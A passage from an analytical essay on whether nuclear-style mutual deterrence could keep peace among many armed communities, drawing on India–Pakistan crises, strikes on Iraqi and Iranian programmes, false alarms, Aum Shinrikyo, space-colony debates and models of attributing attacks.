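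Bailo and Goldsmith tested the paradox by constructing artificial comparison cases. For India and Pakistan, they blended other rivalries, mainly Egypt–Israel and Greece–Turkey, in the proportions that best reproduced the level of conflict before 1990, when they consider Pakistan to have become a nuclear state. After 1990, conflict stayed roughly level in the blend but jumped between India and Pakistan. Using the same method, they found no increase for China and India after 1988. For North Korea and the United States, conflict after 2006 was lower than in the blend, though only four years of data were available.

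So the paradox fits one case in three, and that case is one of the two that led scholars to believe in it. Pakistan had also sent fighters into Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, long before it had a bomb. The measure of conflict may also be flawed. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) attributes the literature's mixed results to its neglect of indirect conflicts, which would include fighting through proxies.

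The fighting of May 2025 began with such a dispute. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting cross-border terrorism, which Pakistan denied. India launched missile strikes on 7 May, Pakistan struck back, and the two agreed a ceasefire on 10 May. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count this as the sixth militarised crisis between the two countries since the 1998 nuclear tests. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds that it went further than the earlier ones in the reach of the strikes, the weapons used and the damage done.

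Pearls and Irritations' *India–Pakistan conflict tests the limits of nuclear deterrence* describes how India's military action reached further over successive crises. In 1999 India fought only on its own side of the Line of Control. In 2016 it attacked suspected militant bases in Pakistani-administered Kashmir, in 2019 a site just inside Pakistan proper, and in 2025 targets in Punjab, the Pakistani heartland. Each crisis ended without nuclear use, which may have led both governments to believe they could go a little further in the next one.

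Fear of nuclear war probably helped end the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan after four days. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes past de-escalation to a "mutual confidence", based on a shared fear of nuclear war, that neither side will force the other to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. But the ceasefire also followed a good deal of outside diplomacy, mostly American.

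### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Waltz thought preventive strikes unpromising because a state that strikes early must then keep bombing the country or occupy it. On 7 June 1981, the year he published this view, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not started operating. Menachem Begin's government said it had acted to stop Iraq from making atomic bombs to use against Israel. Waltz judged that the raid had made Arab governments more determined and more secretive. Iraq then pursued a larger, hidden programme to enrich uranium, which ended only with the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed. But a single strike can sometimes be enough. Syria never rebuilt the reactor in the east of the country that Israel destroyed in 2007.

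Iran was a harder target because it had several sites and many trained staff. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, saying that it had to stop Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. On 22 June the United States joined in with attacks meant to destroy the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire took effect two days later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but inspectors had never seen. American officials said the attacks had set the programme back about two years, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of only a few months in a leaked assessment.

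On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Negotiations had been going on that month, and the United States had accused Iran of building up nuclear and missile programmes to threaten it and its allies. Pakistan mediated a truce in April, but fighting resumed on 8 July.

By November 2026 outsiders knew less about the programme than before the first bombs fell. Reuters reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was still shut out of the bombed sites and was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, describes the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accusing Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's reply, as reported in the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that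 monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), was that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats. It had also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, the level usually associated with weapons, according to Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*

Waltz was largely right about what such strikes achieve. The attackers had to strike again within a year, and they drove away the inspectors who could have told them what was left. But he was not completely vindicated, because Iran had not tested a bomb, and the attackers may yet keep it from building one by bombing repeatedly, with consequences they are willing to accept.

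However, his argument for the safe spread of nuclear weapons also needed governments to see that such strikes were unpromising and therefore refrain, but governments launched them. This supports Sagan's requirement that a rival must get through the building phase without being attacked. It gives less support to his explanation, because he expected the pressure to attack to come from officers, and elected civilians ordered the attacks on Osirak and Iran. A community in a pluralist order that wanted a deterrent would have to survive the same phase, and it would learn from these cases to build in secret.

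### False alarms and accidents

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, carrying two hydrogen bombs, each more than two hundred times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. One of the two bombs went through most of the steps of a deliberate release. Its parachute opened, and on landing it produced a firing signal. One switch, still set to "safe", kept it from exploding, and an American weapons-safety engineer who reviewed the case in 1969 concluded that nothing else had prevented a catastrophe. The prospect of retaliation played no part in causing the danger or preventing an explosion, because nobody had made or misread a threat.

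On 9 November 1979 the screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test software simulating an attack had somehow got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

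A similar Soviet false alarm left less margin for error. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was responsible for passing warnings up the chain of command. Ground radars could not yet confirm or refute this one. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

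Waltz's requirement about false alarms helps explain why those of 1979 and 1983 did not lead to war. Each superpower had submarines that could survive a first strike, so it could wait before responding. Two neighbours with a few exposed missiles and five minutes' warning would find it harder to wait. Even so, the system was not designed to rely on Petrov's judgement, and a more obedient officer on the same shift would have reported the warning to leaders who were already nervous.

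Most of the known cases are American, partly because American archives are more open than others. The newer nuclear states have had at least one publicly known incident. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India first blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three officers for not following procedure.

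### How much survival proves

If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1949, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for 77 years. At 3 per cent a year, it would have had slightly less than a 10 per cent chance. The absence of nuclear war therefore makes very high annual risks unlikely, but it barely helps distinguish a risk of 1 per cent a year from one of 0.1 per cent. The difference matters because a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance of war within a century.

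The risk of nuclear war has surely varied, and there are few good estimates of it. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, write that the question "has gotten little scholarly attention" given how much policy depends on it. The wider peace among great powers is also weak evidence for deterrence. In Nautilus' *Here's why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, says the hypothesis that this peace will last is "not on very firm statistical grounds". Big wars were always rare, so we should expect long gaps between them.

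Near misses add information, but optimists note that the safety switch worked at Goldsboro, while pessimists note that every other safeguard failed. Both are right, and the risk depends on how often events reach the last safeguard and how reliable it is. The historical record is also biased for any capability that could kill everybody, because people can only look back on a history in which it has not done so, however dangerous that history was. This distorts the nuclear record only slightly, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors, but the distortion would be greater for a technology more likely to kill everyone.

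Even if the risk has been low, deterrence may not be the only reason. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a nuclear taboo has developed since 1945, leading leaders to see using the weapons as wrong rather than merely against their interests. Her best evidence comes from wars in which the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them against North Vietnam, which had none, even when it was losing the war. Fear of nuclear retaliation does not explain this well on its own, though it may have played some part because North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese backing. American planners also doubted that there were suitable targets and had reason to avoid setting a precedent.

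The taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks. IGCC's *Five questions on the logic of nuclear nonuse* describes how it could compete with the claim that a small, precise nuclear weapon would kill fewer people than conventional fighting. The taboo is also in tension with deterrence, which requires governments to be ready to use nuclear weapons.

Which explanation is right matters for a pluralist order, since deterrence was attractive partly because it seemed to need no shared values. If moral revulsion helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons, communities would have to share at least that revulsion.

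## From two states to many communities

Experience with nuclear deterrence comes mostly from pairs of states, such as the United States and the Soviet Union or India and Pakistan. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Waltz expected eighteen at most. A pluralist order might contain fifty armed communities or several thousand, and many would look nothing like a state. More communities would mean more relationships in which deterrence can fail, and a greater chance that threats cannot influence at least one community.

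### When anyone can destroy anyone

The political scientist Morton Kaplan imagined the extreme case in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), which sets out six models of how states might relate to one another. Five form a rough sequence, from a balance of power among six or seven similar states, through a world of two blocs, to a single world government. The sixth, the "unit veto" system, falls outside this sequence. The economist Kenneth Boulding, in *Theoretical systems and political realities*, his 1958 review of the book, explains that weapons in this system allow any actor, however small and weak, to destroy any other before being destroyed itself. No such system has existed among states. Boulding's nearest parallel is the Wild West, where the Colt revolver, nicknamed "the equalizer", briefly made weak and strong people equals.

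In a unit veto system, every community can destroy every other. This could deter attacks or encourage them, depending on whether the communities' weapons would survive a first strike. If they would, every community can punish an aggressor, and deterrence is as strong as it can be. If they would not, each community is safest striking first, and it has to consider doing so against every neighbour at once. Gunfighters with revolvers face the same problem, since each can kill the other but the one who draws first may walk away unhurt.

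Boulding's main complaint is that Kaplan never asks what determines the size of a nation. He argues that better communications allow larger organisations to function, while cheaper ways of delivering destruction make small states harder to defend. He thought the world might already have reached the point where "only a world state is viable". The number of states has more than doubled since then, which counts against him, although most of the new ones have no catastrophic capability and some rely on a nuclear ally. Mutual deterrence is meant to keep small communities viable by making even the smallest too dangerous to attack.

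### Counting the pairs

Each of *n* communities can come into conflict with *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose that deterrence between any two communities has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing each year. If failures are independent, the chance that deterrence holds between every pair for a year is 0.9999 raised to the power of the number of pairs. The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus that result.

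| Communities | Pairs | Yearly chance of at least one failure | Years until a failure is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.01% | about 6,900 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.45% | about 150 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 11.5% | about 6 |

The figure of 0.01 per cent is invented and optimistic. The record since 1949 does not rule out a yearly risk of 1 per cent for the whole world. If each pair of communities ran a risk that high, deterrence among fifty communities would fail somewhere practically every year.

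The calculation also treats all pairs alike, but real pairs differ greatly. Most communities might have no contact with most of the others. If each of the fifty had only four serious rivals, 100 pairs would matter, and the yearly chance of a failure would be about 1 per cent. The danger would then grow in proportion to the number of communities, not its square. But how many rivals a community has depends partly on the weapons. Waltz wrote that a world with several great powers has too many of them for anyone to see clearly what is happening and too few for anyone to be indifferent to it. Fifty communities armed with crossbows could ignore distant neighbours, but if each could kill people everywhere, none could safely ignore any of the others.

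The calculation also assumes that pairs fail independently, which hides how large a failure might be. Many communities might buy the same faulty warning system, or one war might set off others. As long as each pair's own risk stays at 0.01 per cent a year, such links can hardly raise the chance of a year with at least one failure, because that chance cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks, which is 12.25 per cent for fifty communities. Links can, however, make such years much rarer and much worse. If all 1,225 pairs always failed together, a failure would come once in 10,000 years and involve everybody. A pluralist might reasonably prefer a small war every nine years to a rare war that involves every community.

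The calculation also keeps each pair's risk at 0.01 per cent however many communities are watching. Waltz thought that onlookers would lower it.

### What bystanders do to a quarrel

Waltz answered worries about the number of nuclear states by arguing that a larger number makes an attacker's position harder to calculate. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge quotes this argument in her chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). Once Britain and France had nuclear weapons, Soviet leaders had to worry that a move in Europe would lead one of them to retaliate and draw in the Americans. Waltz wrote that "somebody might have retaliated", and that this was all a would-be attacker needed to know.

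In the deterrence condition, bystanders would raise *r*, the chance of retaliation. Suppose one of the fifty communities attacks another, and each of the 48 bystanders independently has only a 5 per cent chance of punishing the attacker. The chance that at least one does so is about 91 per cent. If bystanders did respond this way, even a community that had lost its own weapons might be safe.

However, Waltz's example relies on Britain, France and the United States being allied against the Soviet Union. Fifty communities with no such alliance would have less reason to avenge one another. His reply is also in tension with his 1981 argument that uncertainty about who threatens whom makes a world of many great powers more warlike than a world of two. He avoided this difficulty at the time by predicting that the spread of nuclear weapons would leave the two superpowers far ahead of everyone else.

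The extra caution would make fifty communities as safe as two only if it reduced each pair's risk to 1/1,225 of what it was. Halving that risk would still leave a yearly chance of failure of about 6 per cent. Talmadge doubts that the effect is large, because nuclear states already have such strong reasons to avoid war that another can change little. She expects that having more nuclear rivals will be somewhat better "until it is much worse".

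Talmadge's own argument for extra caution is about what happens after a war. Suppose states A, B and C have 25 nuclear weapons each. A and B fight, leaving A with ten weapons and B with two. If they were the only nuclear states, A would in some sense have won. But C still has 25, more than twice as many as the other two combined, and may be able to coerce both. A state thinking of starting a war therefore has to consider any rival that would stay out of it. American planners did so in the early 1970s, when China's arsenal was still rudimentary. Declassified documents show that they wanted an option to strike China during a war with the Soviet Union, so that China would not emerge from it as "the dominant nuclear power".

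Talmadge's reason for caution conflicts with Waltz's. If a bystander gains most by staying out, it has little reason to punish an attacker on the victim's behalf. It may even gain by provoking a war between two rivals, a danger the strategist Henry Rowen called catalytic nuclear war. So a community cannot count on bystanders both to avenge it and to stay out while the survivors weaken each other.

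The fear of a third party also leads states to build more weapons. Waltz argued that a few bombs would be enough to deter a rival, but a state that wants some left over for C needs more than it would for B alone. This buildup can spread from one rivalry to the next. China improves its forces because of the United States, India responds to China, and Pakistan responds to India, which gives India a reason to build still more. Larger arsenals bring more of the accidents that Sagan fears.

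Talmadge's greater concern is that many-sided rivalries create more ways for a crisis to start by accident. A signal from one state to another may also reach a third, which may not know about the quarrel and may think the signal is meant for it. Something close to this happened in autumn 1969. After that year's border fighting with China, Soviet officials were making nuclear threats and sounding out the Americans about an attack on China's nuclear weapons. The Americans discouraged the idea, but China's leaders did not know that and concluded that Washington supported it. Three times they became convinced that an attack was imminent. They evacuated cities and put their missiles on alert, which was itself dangerous because the missiles used volatile liquid fuel.

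In the same weeks, President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping the Soviet Union would notice and press North Vietnam into a peace deal. Soviet leaders noticed, but their ambassador had nothing new to say about Vietnam and complained instead that the United States was seeking closer ties with China. Talmadge thinks the Soviets may have read the alert as a warning to leave China alone. When Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, learned of the Chinese alert, he wondered whether it was a response to the American one. In fact, China had gone on alert because it feared a Soviet attack.

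Sagan also credits an American alert with helping to restrain the Soviet Union that year. If Talmadge's reading of the Soviet response is right, the alert did so by accident, because it was a signal about Vietnam. Waltz could fairly cite this as a case of confusion leading to restraint. Talmadge argues that nothing guarantees the same result next time, and that China might have reacted badly if it had detected the alert. Only three countries were involved. Ten communities contain 120 possible groups of three, and fifty contain 19,600.

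### Which communities a threat can reach

States are easy to threaten because they have a government in a known location. Other communities may not, and four things determine whether a threat can influence them.

To be deterred, a community needs a location where retaliation would mainly hit the people responsible. A religious order with members in forty cities has no such location, and neither does a network whose members meet only online. Retaliating against either with a powerful weapon would mostly kill other people. The community must also have something to lose, such as land, wealth or the lives of its members.

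Deterrence works only if a community's leaders care about what they would lose. Waltz required only that rulers be sensitive to costs, and most rulers of states probably are, because they usually wanted power and don't want to lose it. The founder of a small community built around a prophecy may have very different aims.

Finally, deterrence requires leaders to control their own members. A threat can change only the decisions of people who pay attention to it, so frightening a council does little good if a single technician can release the weapon without permission. This is awkward for a pluralist like Kukathas, who wants communities to depend on their members' willingness to stay, because such loose associations are hard to deter.

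Here the danger grows with the number of communities, not the number of pairs. If, again only for illustration, each community has a 2 per cent chance of being one that threats cannot deter, the chance that there is at least one such community is about 4 per cent for two communities, 18 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for fifty. The rate might well be higher in a pluralist order than in the present world, since a pluralist order is meant to let people found communities on unusual values.

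### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented example of a group that threats failed to deter. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, prophesied that a war would end the present world and that his followers would survive it. By the early 1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, large compounds near Mount Fuji and a staff of trained scientists. On 20 March 1995 five of its members punctured bags of the nerve agent sarin on crowded trains in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

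The cult had been trying to kill large numbers of people for years. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that its earlier attacks are less well known. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in Matsumoto, aiming at judges hearing a case against it, and killed eight people. It also sprayed what it hoped were botulinum toxin and anthrax, without any known deaths. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive non-state one yet discovered. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) describes the cult's attempts to acquire nuclear weapons too.

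The police could find and raid Aum's compounds. But its members lived among people who had nothing to do with the group, so nobody could have threatened it with the kind of retaliation that nuclear states threaten against each other. Its members had only arrest to fear, and the police moved slowly, partly because Aum had legal protection as a religious corporation.

Aum also had much to lose, including property worth many millions of dollars, but its beliefs made that loss matter less. Members who expected a final war that only the faithful would survive had little reason to protect buildings, and they might see a catastrophe as proof that their prophet was right. Asahara may have been easier to frighten. When the police found him in May 1995, he was hiding in a tiny concealed room with a large amount of cash, which suggests that he wanted to stay alive and free.

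Defences did not discourage the cult either, and Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade it, which counts against deterrence by denial. The leaders were in no condition to learn from their failures. Knowledge Should Be Free (2021), a blog, summarises an article by the terrorism researcher William Rosenau that describes them as paranoid and distracted. They briefly dropped their main biological project to pursue the Ebola virus or a laser weapon. Their scientists ate poorly, slept too little and regularly took LSD.

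The threat of punishment did have an effect, but it led the cult first to hide its weapons and then to use them. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near one of the compounds. The cult responded by destroying most of its stock and disguising the factory as a shrine. In March its leaders learned that the police were about to raid them, and they ordered the attack on the underground to disrupt the raids. A state with exposed missiles might fire them early for a similar reason. The cult made the sarin for the attack in a hurry and it was impure, which probably saved many lives.

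Control over members is the most revealing of the four tests. Asahara had so much control that a heart surgeon and several trained physicists released a nerve agent among strangers because he told them to. Japan, however, lacked control over its members. It had territory, wealth and leaders who wanted to keep both, so any foreign government could have deterred it from using sarin. But a threat against Japan would have reached officials who had no wish to use the weapon and no idea that an attack was coming. In a pluralist order that leaves communities to run their own affairs, a group like Aum could hide inside a harmless community or found its own.

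Japan avoided a much larger massacre mainly because the cult was incompetent. Rosenau takes the cult's failure as evidence that biological weapons are hard to make, contrary to what American officials had claimed. This evidence would no longer be reassuring if such weapons became easier to make.

### Militant groups that respond to threats

Aum was one strange group, and its behavior cannot show what other militant groups would do. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult a key data point because there are so few cases to study. Most armed groups want something more ordinary than the end of the world, such as territory, the release of prisoners or a share of political power. An enemy can withhold or destroy those things, and the groups often rely on local people who would blame them for a disaster.

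The political scientists Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in 2006 that states can deter many such groups by putting the groups' political aims at risk. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. The Front backed away from working with the terrorist network Jemaah Islamiyah when doing so endangered its negotiations with the government and the prospect of American aid.

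Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and militia, had even more in common with a state. It had known strongholds, ran schools and hospitals, and depended on the support of Lebanese Shiites. In July 2006 it captured two Israeli soldiers, and Israel responded with a month of war that devastated parts of Lebanon. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the operation if he had known it would lead to such a war. The border then stayed fairly quiet for 17 years, although Hezbollah acquired tens of thousands of rockets. It began firing again on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel.

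This record supports Waltz's view that rulers do not have to be moderate, or even lead states, to respond to threats. It also suggests that a community's values matter less than whether it wants things its enemies can take away. A strict religious settlement that hopes to last for centuries may be easier to deter than a tolerant one whose members have all decided that life is worthless. But deterrence failed in 2023, after 17 quiet years, because of an alliance with a third party. Most of the weapons Hezbollah used could destroy a building. If they had been capable of catastrophe, 17 years would not have been long enough.

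### Colonies in space

Writers on space settlement have debated mutual deterrence on a much larger scale. Humanity might spread into thousands or billions of colonies, each with its own laws and perhaps its own biology. The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in Nautilus in 2018 that neither a common government nor deterrence could keep the peace among them.

Torres argues that colonies will come to understand and trust one another less as their populations adapt to new environments and redesign their own bodies. Each then arms for defence, which looks to its neighbours like preparation for attack. International relations theorists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace. Thomas Hobbes's solution was a ruler strong enough to enforce the law, but the colonies are too far apart for that to work. A colony near the star Gliese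 581, about 20 light years from Earth, would have to wait some 40 years for Earth to answer a call for help.

Deterrence is the alternative, and Torres thinks it would fail too. A victim with countless neighbours might not know which had attacked, and the weapons could be so powerful that a brief gap in a colony's defences would be fatal. A colony that doubts its ability to retaliate, or suspects that its neighbours doubt it, has a reason to attack first, even if it is not malicious. Some colonies might also be impossible to deter. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), the philosopher John Danaher describes one of Torres's examples, a colony that decides to end all suffering by killing every creature that can suffer. The threat of retaliation would not deter such a colony, because its own destruction would serve the same aim.

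The political scientist Daniel Deudney is mostly concerned with our own solar system. According to a review by the engineer Kenneth Roy (2020), Deudney argues in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Settlements would depend on fragile life support, so they would have to watch their inhabitants closely and might become small tyrannies. They might also fight one another, or Earth, using enormous energies. Deudney compares the result to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". He and Torres both conclude that humanity should hold back from colonising space, so each proposes a global restriction on settlement rather than on any particular weapon.

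Their critics reply that the distance isolating communities also protects them. Danaher asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing, since they would not be competing with him for anything. He also worries that the people most likely to launch a pre-emptive attack are those who have learned to treat every remote danger as urgent. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that some colonies might cut themselves off deliberately. It compares war between planets to war between Europe and the Americas in earlier times, when the journey made war pointless. This comparison weakens the essay's argument, because the ocean protected the Americas only until Europeans learned to cross it.

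Milan Ćirković gives the fullest answer in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage over an expedition that had travelled for decades, and could destroy whatever it came to steal. Billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources at less risk. Breaking up a galaxy, as Torres imagines some weapon doing, would take more energy than 3,000 stars like the Sun would release if they were converted entirely into energy. Ćirković also expects future people to outgrow the aggression that evolution gave their ancestors, but this argument is much weaker because, as he admits, goals and ideologies can cause conflict on their own.

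Ćirković's stronger objection is that Torres treats all distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, so settlements there could share a government. The delays become too long for that only across a large part of the galaxy. But this is less reassuring about Deudney's settlements, which would be close enough to fight. Roy rejects most of Deudney's case, but he asks how Earth could protect itself from one deranged person in control of an asteroid and has no answer.

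Communities on Earth would be in a worse position than most of these colonies, because they could differ as much as Torres fears without light years of empty space to protect them. Ćirković uses this point to object to Torres's argument. If diversity leads to war, he says, it should do so sooner on a crowded planet, and anyone who accepts the argument would have to suppress diversity here too. He finds that conclusion repugnant, and notes that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity.

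But Torres's argument depends on communities distrusting one another and on weapons they cannot defend against. Removing either condition would weaken the argument. Someone who values diversity could therefore accept much of what Torres says about weapons and conclude that weapons should be restricted rather than diversity.

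## Tracing an attack to its source

Torres doubted that a colony with countless neighbours would know which of them had attacked it. Fifty communities on one planet could have the same trouble. Deterrence requires that a × r × L > G, where *a* is the chance of identifying the attacker, *r* is the chance of retaliation, *L* is the loss it inflicts and *G* is the gain from attacking. In the missile example, *a* was 0.95, *r* was 0.8 and *L* was 100, which gave an expected loss of 76 against a gain of 5. If the attack comes through a computer network instead, and the victim has only a 0.05 chance of tracing it, the expected loss falls to 4. That is less than the gain, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters the attack.

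An optimist can reply that the victim should threaten harsher retaliation. With these numbers, any *L* above 125 restores deterrence, and an *L* of 1,000 raises the expected loss to 40. Waltz made the same argument about a small *r*.

The reply assumes that *r* stays at 0.8, but it may not. Investigators usually cannot tell a government for certain who carried out an attack. A government that is 60 per cent sure of the culprit has a 40 per cent chance of destroying the wrong city, and a harsher punishment makes that mistake worse. Raising *L* may therefore lower *r*. If *r* drops below 0.1, the attack again benefits the attacker, even with an *L* of 1,000.

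Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) describes a case in which doubt about the attacker's identity seems to have kept the United States from retaliating. In the early 2000s, hackers broke into American military networks and took the Air Force's flight-planning software, among other things. Experts suspected the Chinese government but could not rule out Chinese civilians acting alone or another country posing as China.

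The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubt that uncertainty about who sponsored a graver attack would restrain a government. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* quotes their hypothetical in which Hezbollah bombs Israel with weapons that Israel suspects Iran supplied. They ask whether anyone can imagine "lingering doubts about sponsorship" keeping Israel from hitting Tehran hard.

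A victim that strikes on suspicion will sometimes punish communities that did nothing, which also weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose a community has a 30 per cent chance of suffering retaliation if it attacks and a 28 per cent chance if it does not. Attacking adds only 2 percentage points to its risk. If retaliation causes a loss *L* of 100, the extra expected loss is 2, which is less than the gain of 5 from attacking.

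### A model of uncertain blame

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem mathematically, with cyberattacks in mind. The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one of them, determined by chance, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender cannot see that decision and sees only a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as which systems the intruder entered, where the servers were and how the intruder wrote the code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

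The model measures an attacker's gain, *x*, relative to the loss from suffering retaliation, which is set at 1. The defender loses *K* if attacked. Retaliating against the culprit gives the defender a benefit, *y*, which is always smaller than *K*, so the defender would rather avoid the attack than avenge it. Retaliating against an innocent party brings *y* − 1, a net loss. Each attacker knows its own *x*, and only the defender knows *y*.

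With these payoffs, the defender retaliates against a suspect if *y* is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. If *y* is 0.25, for example, the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure of the suspect's guilt. An attacker attacks if *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. The model assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew the culprit, so any reluctance comes from doubt about who did it. This supports the worry that *r* falls with *a*.

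The defender can make three kinds of error:

- A false alarm is a signal of an attack when nobody has attacked. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. In fact, the Michigan Democratic Party had hired people to simulate a Russian intrusion.
- In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. European researchers eventually found the worm.
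- Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. A supposed lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0 at first got the blame for the 2016 theft of Democratic Party files. American authorities later concluded that Russian security agencies had done it and had been posing as him.

### Why one aggressor emboldens the rest

Suppose a community detects every attack and never has a false alarm, but its evidence doesn't show who attacked. It has three neighbours, A, B and C, who were equally likely to have had the opportunity. The probability that a given neighbour was responsible is its probability of attacking when it can, divided by the sum of that probability for all three. If all three attack with probability 0.1, each has a 0.1/0.3, or 33 per cent, chance of being responsible.

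Now A becomes more aggressive and attacks with probability 0.4. The three probabilities add up to 0.6, so A draws 0.4/0.6, or 67 per cent, of the suspicion. B's and C's shares fall to 0.1/0.6, or 17 per cent each, although neither has changed its behaviour.

B's response depends on how certain the victim must be before it retaliates. Suppose the victim's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, so that its chance of retaliating against a suspect equals its suspicion of that suspect. If B would gain from an attack a quarter of what it would lose to retaliation, attacking becomes worthwhile when the victim's suspicion of B falls from 33 to 17 per cent. B therefore attacks more often, and so does C. Baliga and colleagues show that, in their model, a rise in any one actor's aggressiveness always leads all the others to attack at least as often as before, and usually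 more.

The escalation is limited because B and C attract more suspicion as they become more aggressive. If both rose to 0.2, each would have 25 per cent of the suspicion and A would have 50 per cent. The model always has a single outcome, although it can be a bad one. If all three neighbours began with equal shares of the blame and doubled their attacks together, each would still carry a third of it. The victim would suffer twice as many attacks, but no neighbour would face a greater risk per attack.

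If a community assumes that every attack comes from its worst enemy, its other neighbours can attack without fear of retaliation. It therefore cannot work out how to deter one neighbour without considering the others. Baliga and colleagues make this objection to the American defence strategy of 2018, which concentrated on China and Russia.

Having more neighbours also makes it harder for a community to be sure which one attacked it. Suppose it has to be more than 75 per cent sure and starts with three equally likely suspects. It then needs evidence that is more than 6 times as probable if one particular suspect did it as if either of the others did. With 49 equally likely suspects, each starts at about 2 per cent, and the evidence has to be more than 144 times as probable. Having more suspects would also make it harder to trace an engineered outbreak or a runaway AI system to its source.

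### Solar Sunrise and the 2018 Olympics

In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered that someone was breaking into its computers. The United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq at the time, and the intrusions came by way of Abu Dhabi. In an inquiry called Solar Sunrise, investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

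This fits the model, in which blame depends on a suspect's reputation as well as on the traces an intruder leaves. The server locations were weak evidence against Iraq, but Iraq was the enemy the Americans had in mind. There is no sign that the teenagers had thought of Iraq taking the blame, so the case does not show that anyone attacked for that reason.

An attack designed to look like someone else's is called a false flag. The hackers who attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang apparently tried this. American officials said that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, carried out the attack through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a believable suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures.

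Baliga and colleagues extended their model to ask whom an attacker would imitate. All else being equal, the attacker prefers to imitate a party that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect, identify or copy. Evidence pointing to such a party is usually right, so the victim has less reason to suspect anyone else. A reputation for hacking can also make it easier for a party to deny its own attacks. In 2009 researchers traced a spying network called GhostNet to China, but they could not rule out that another state was working from Chinese territory to mislead them. The more plausible that is, the more easily real Chinese attackers can deny responsibility.

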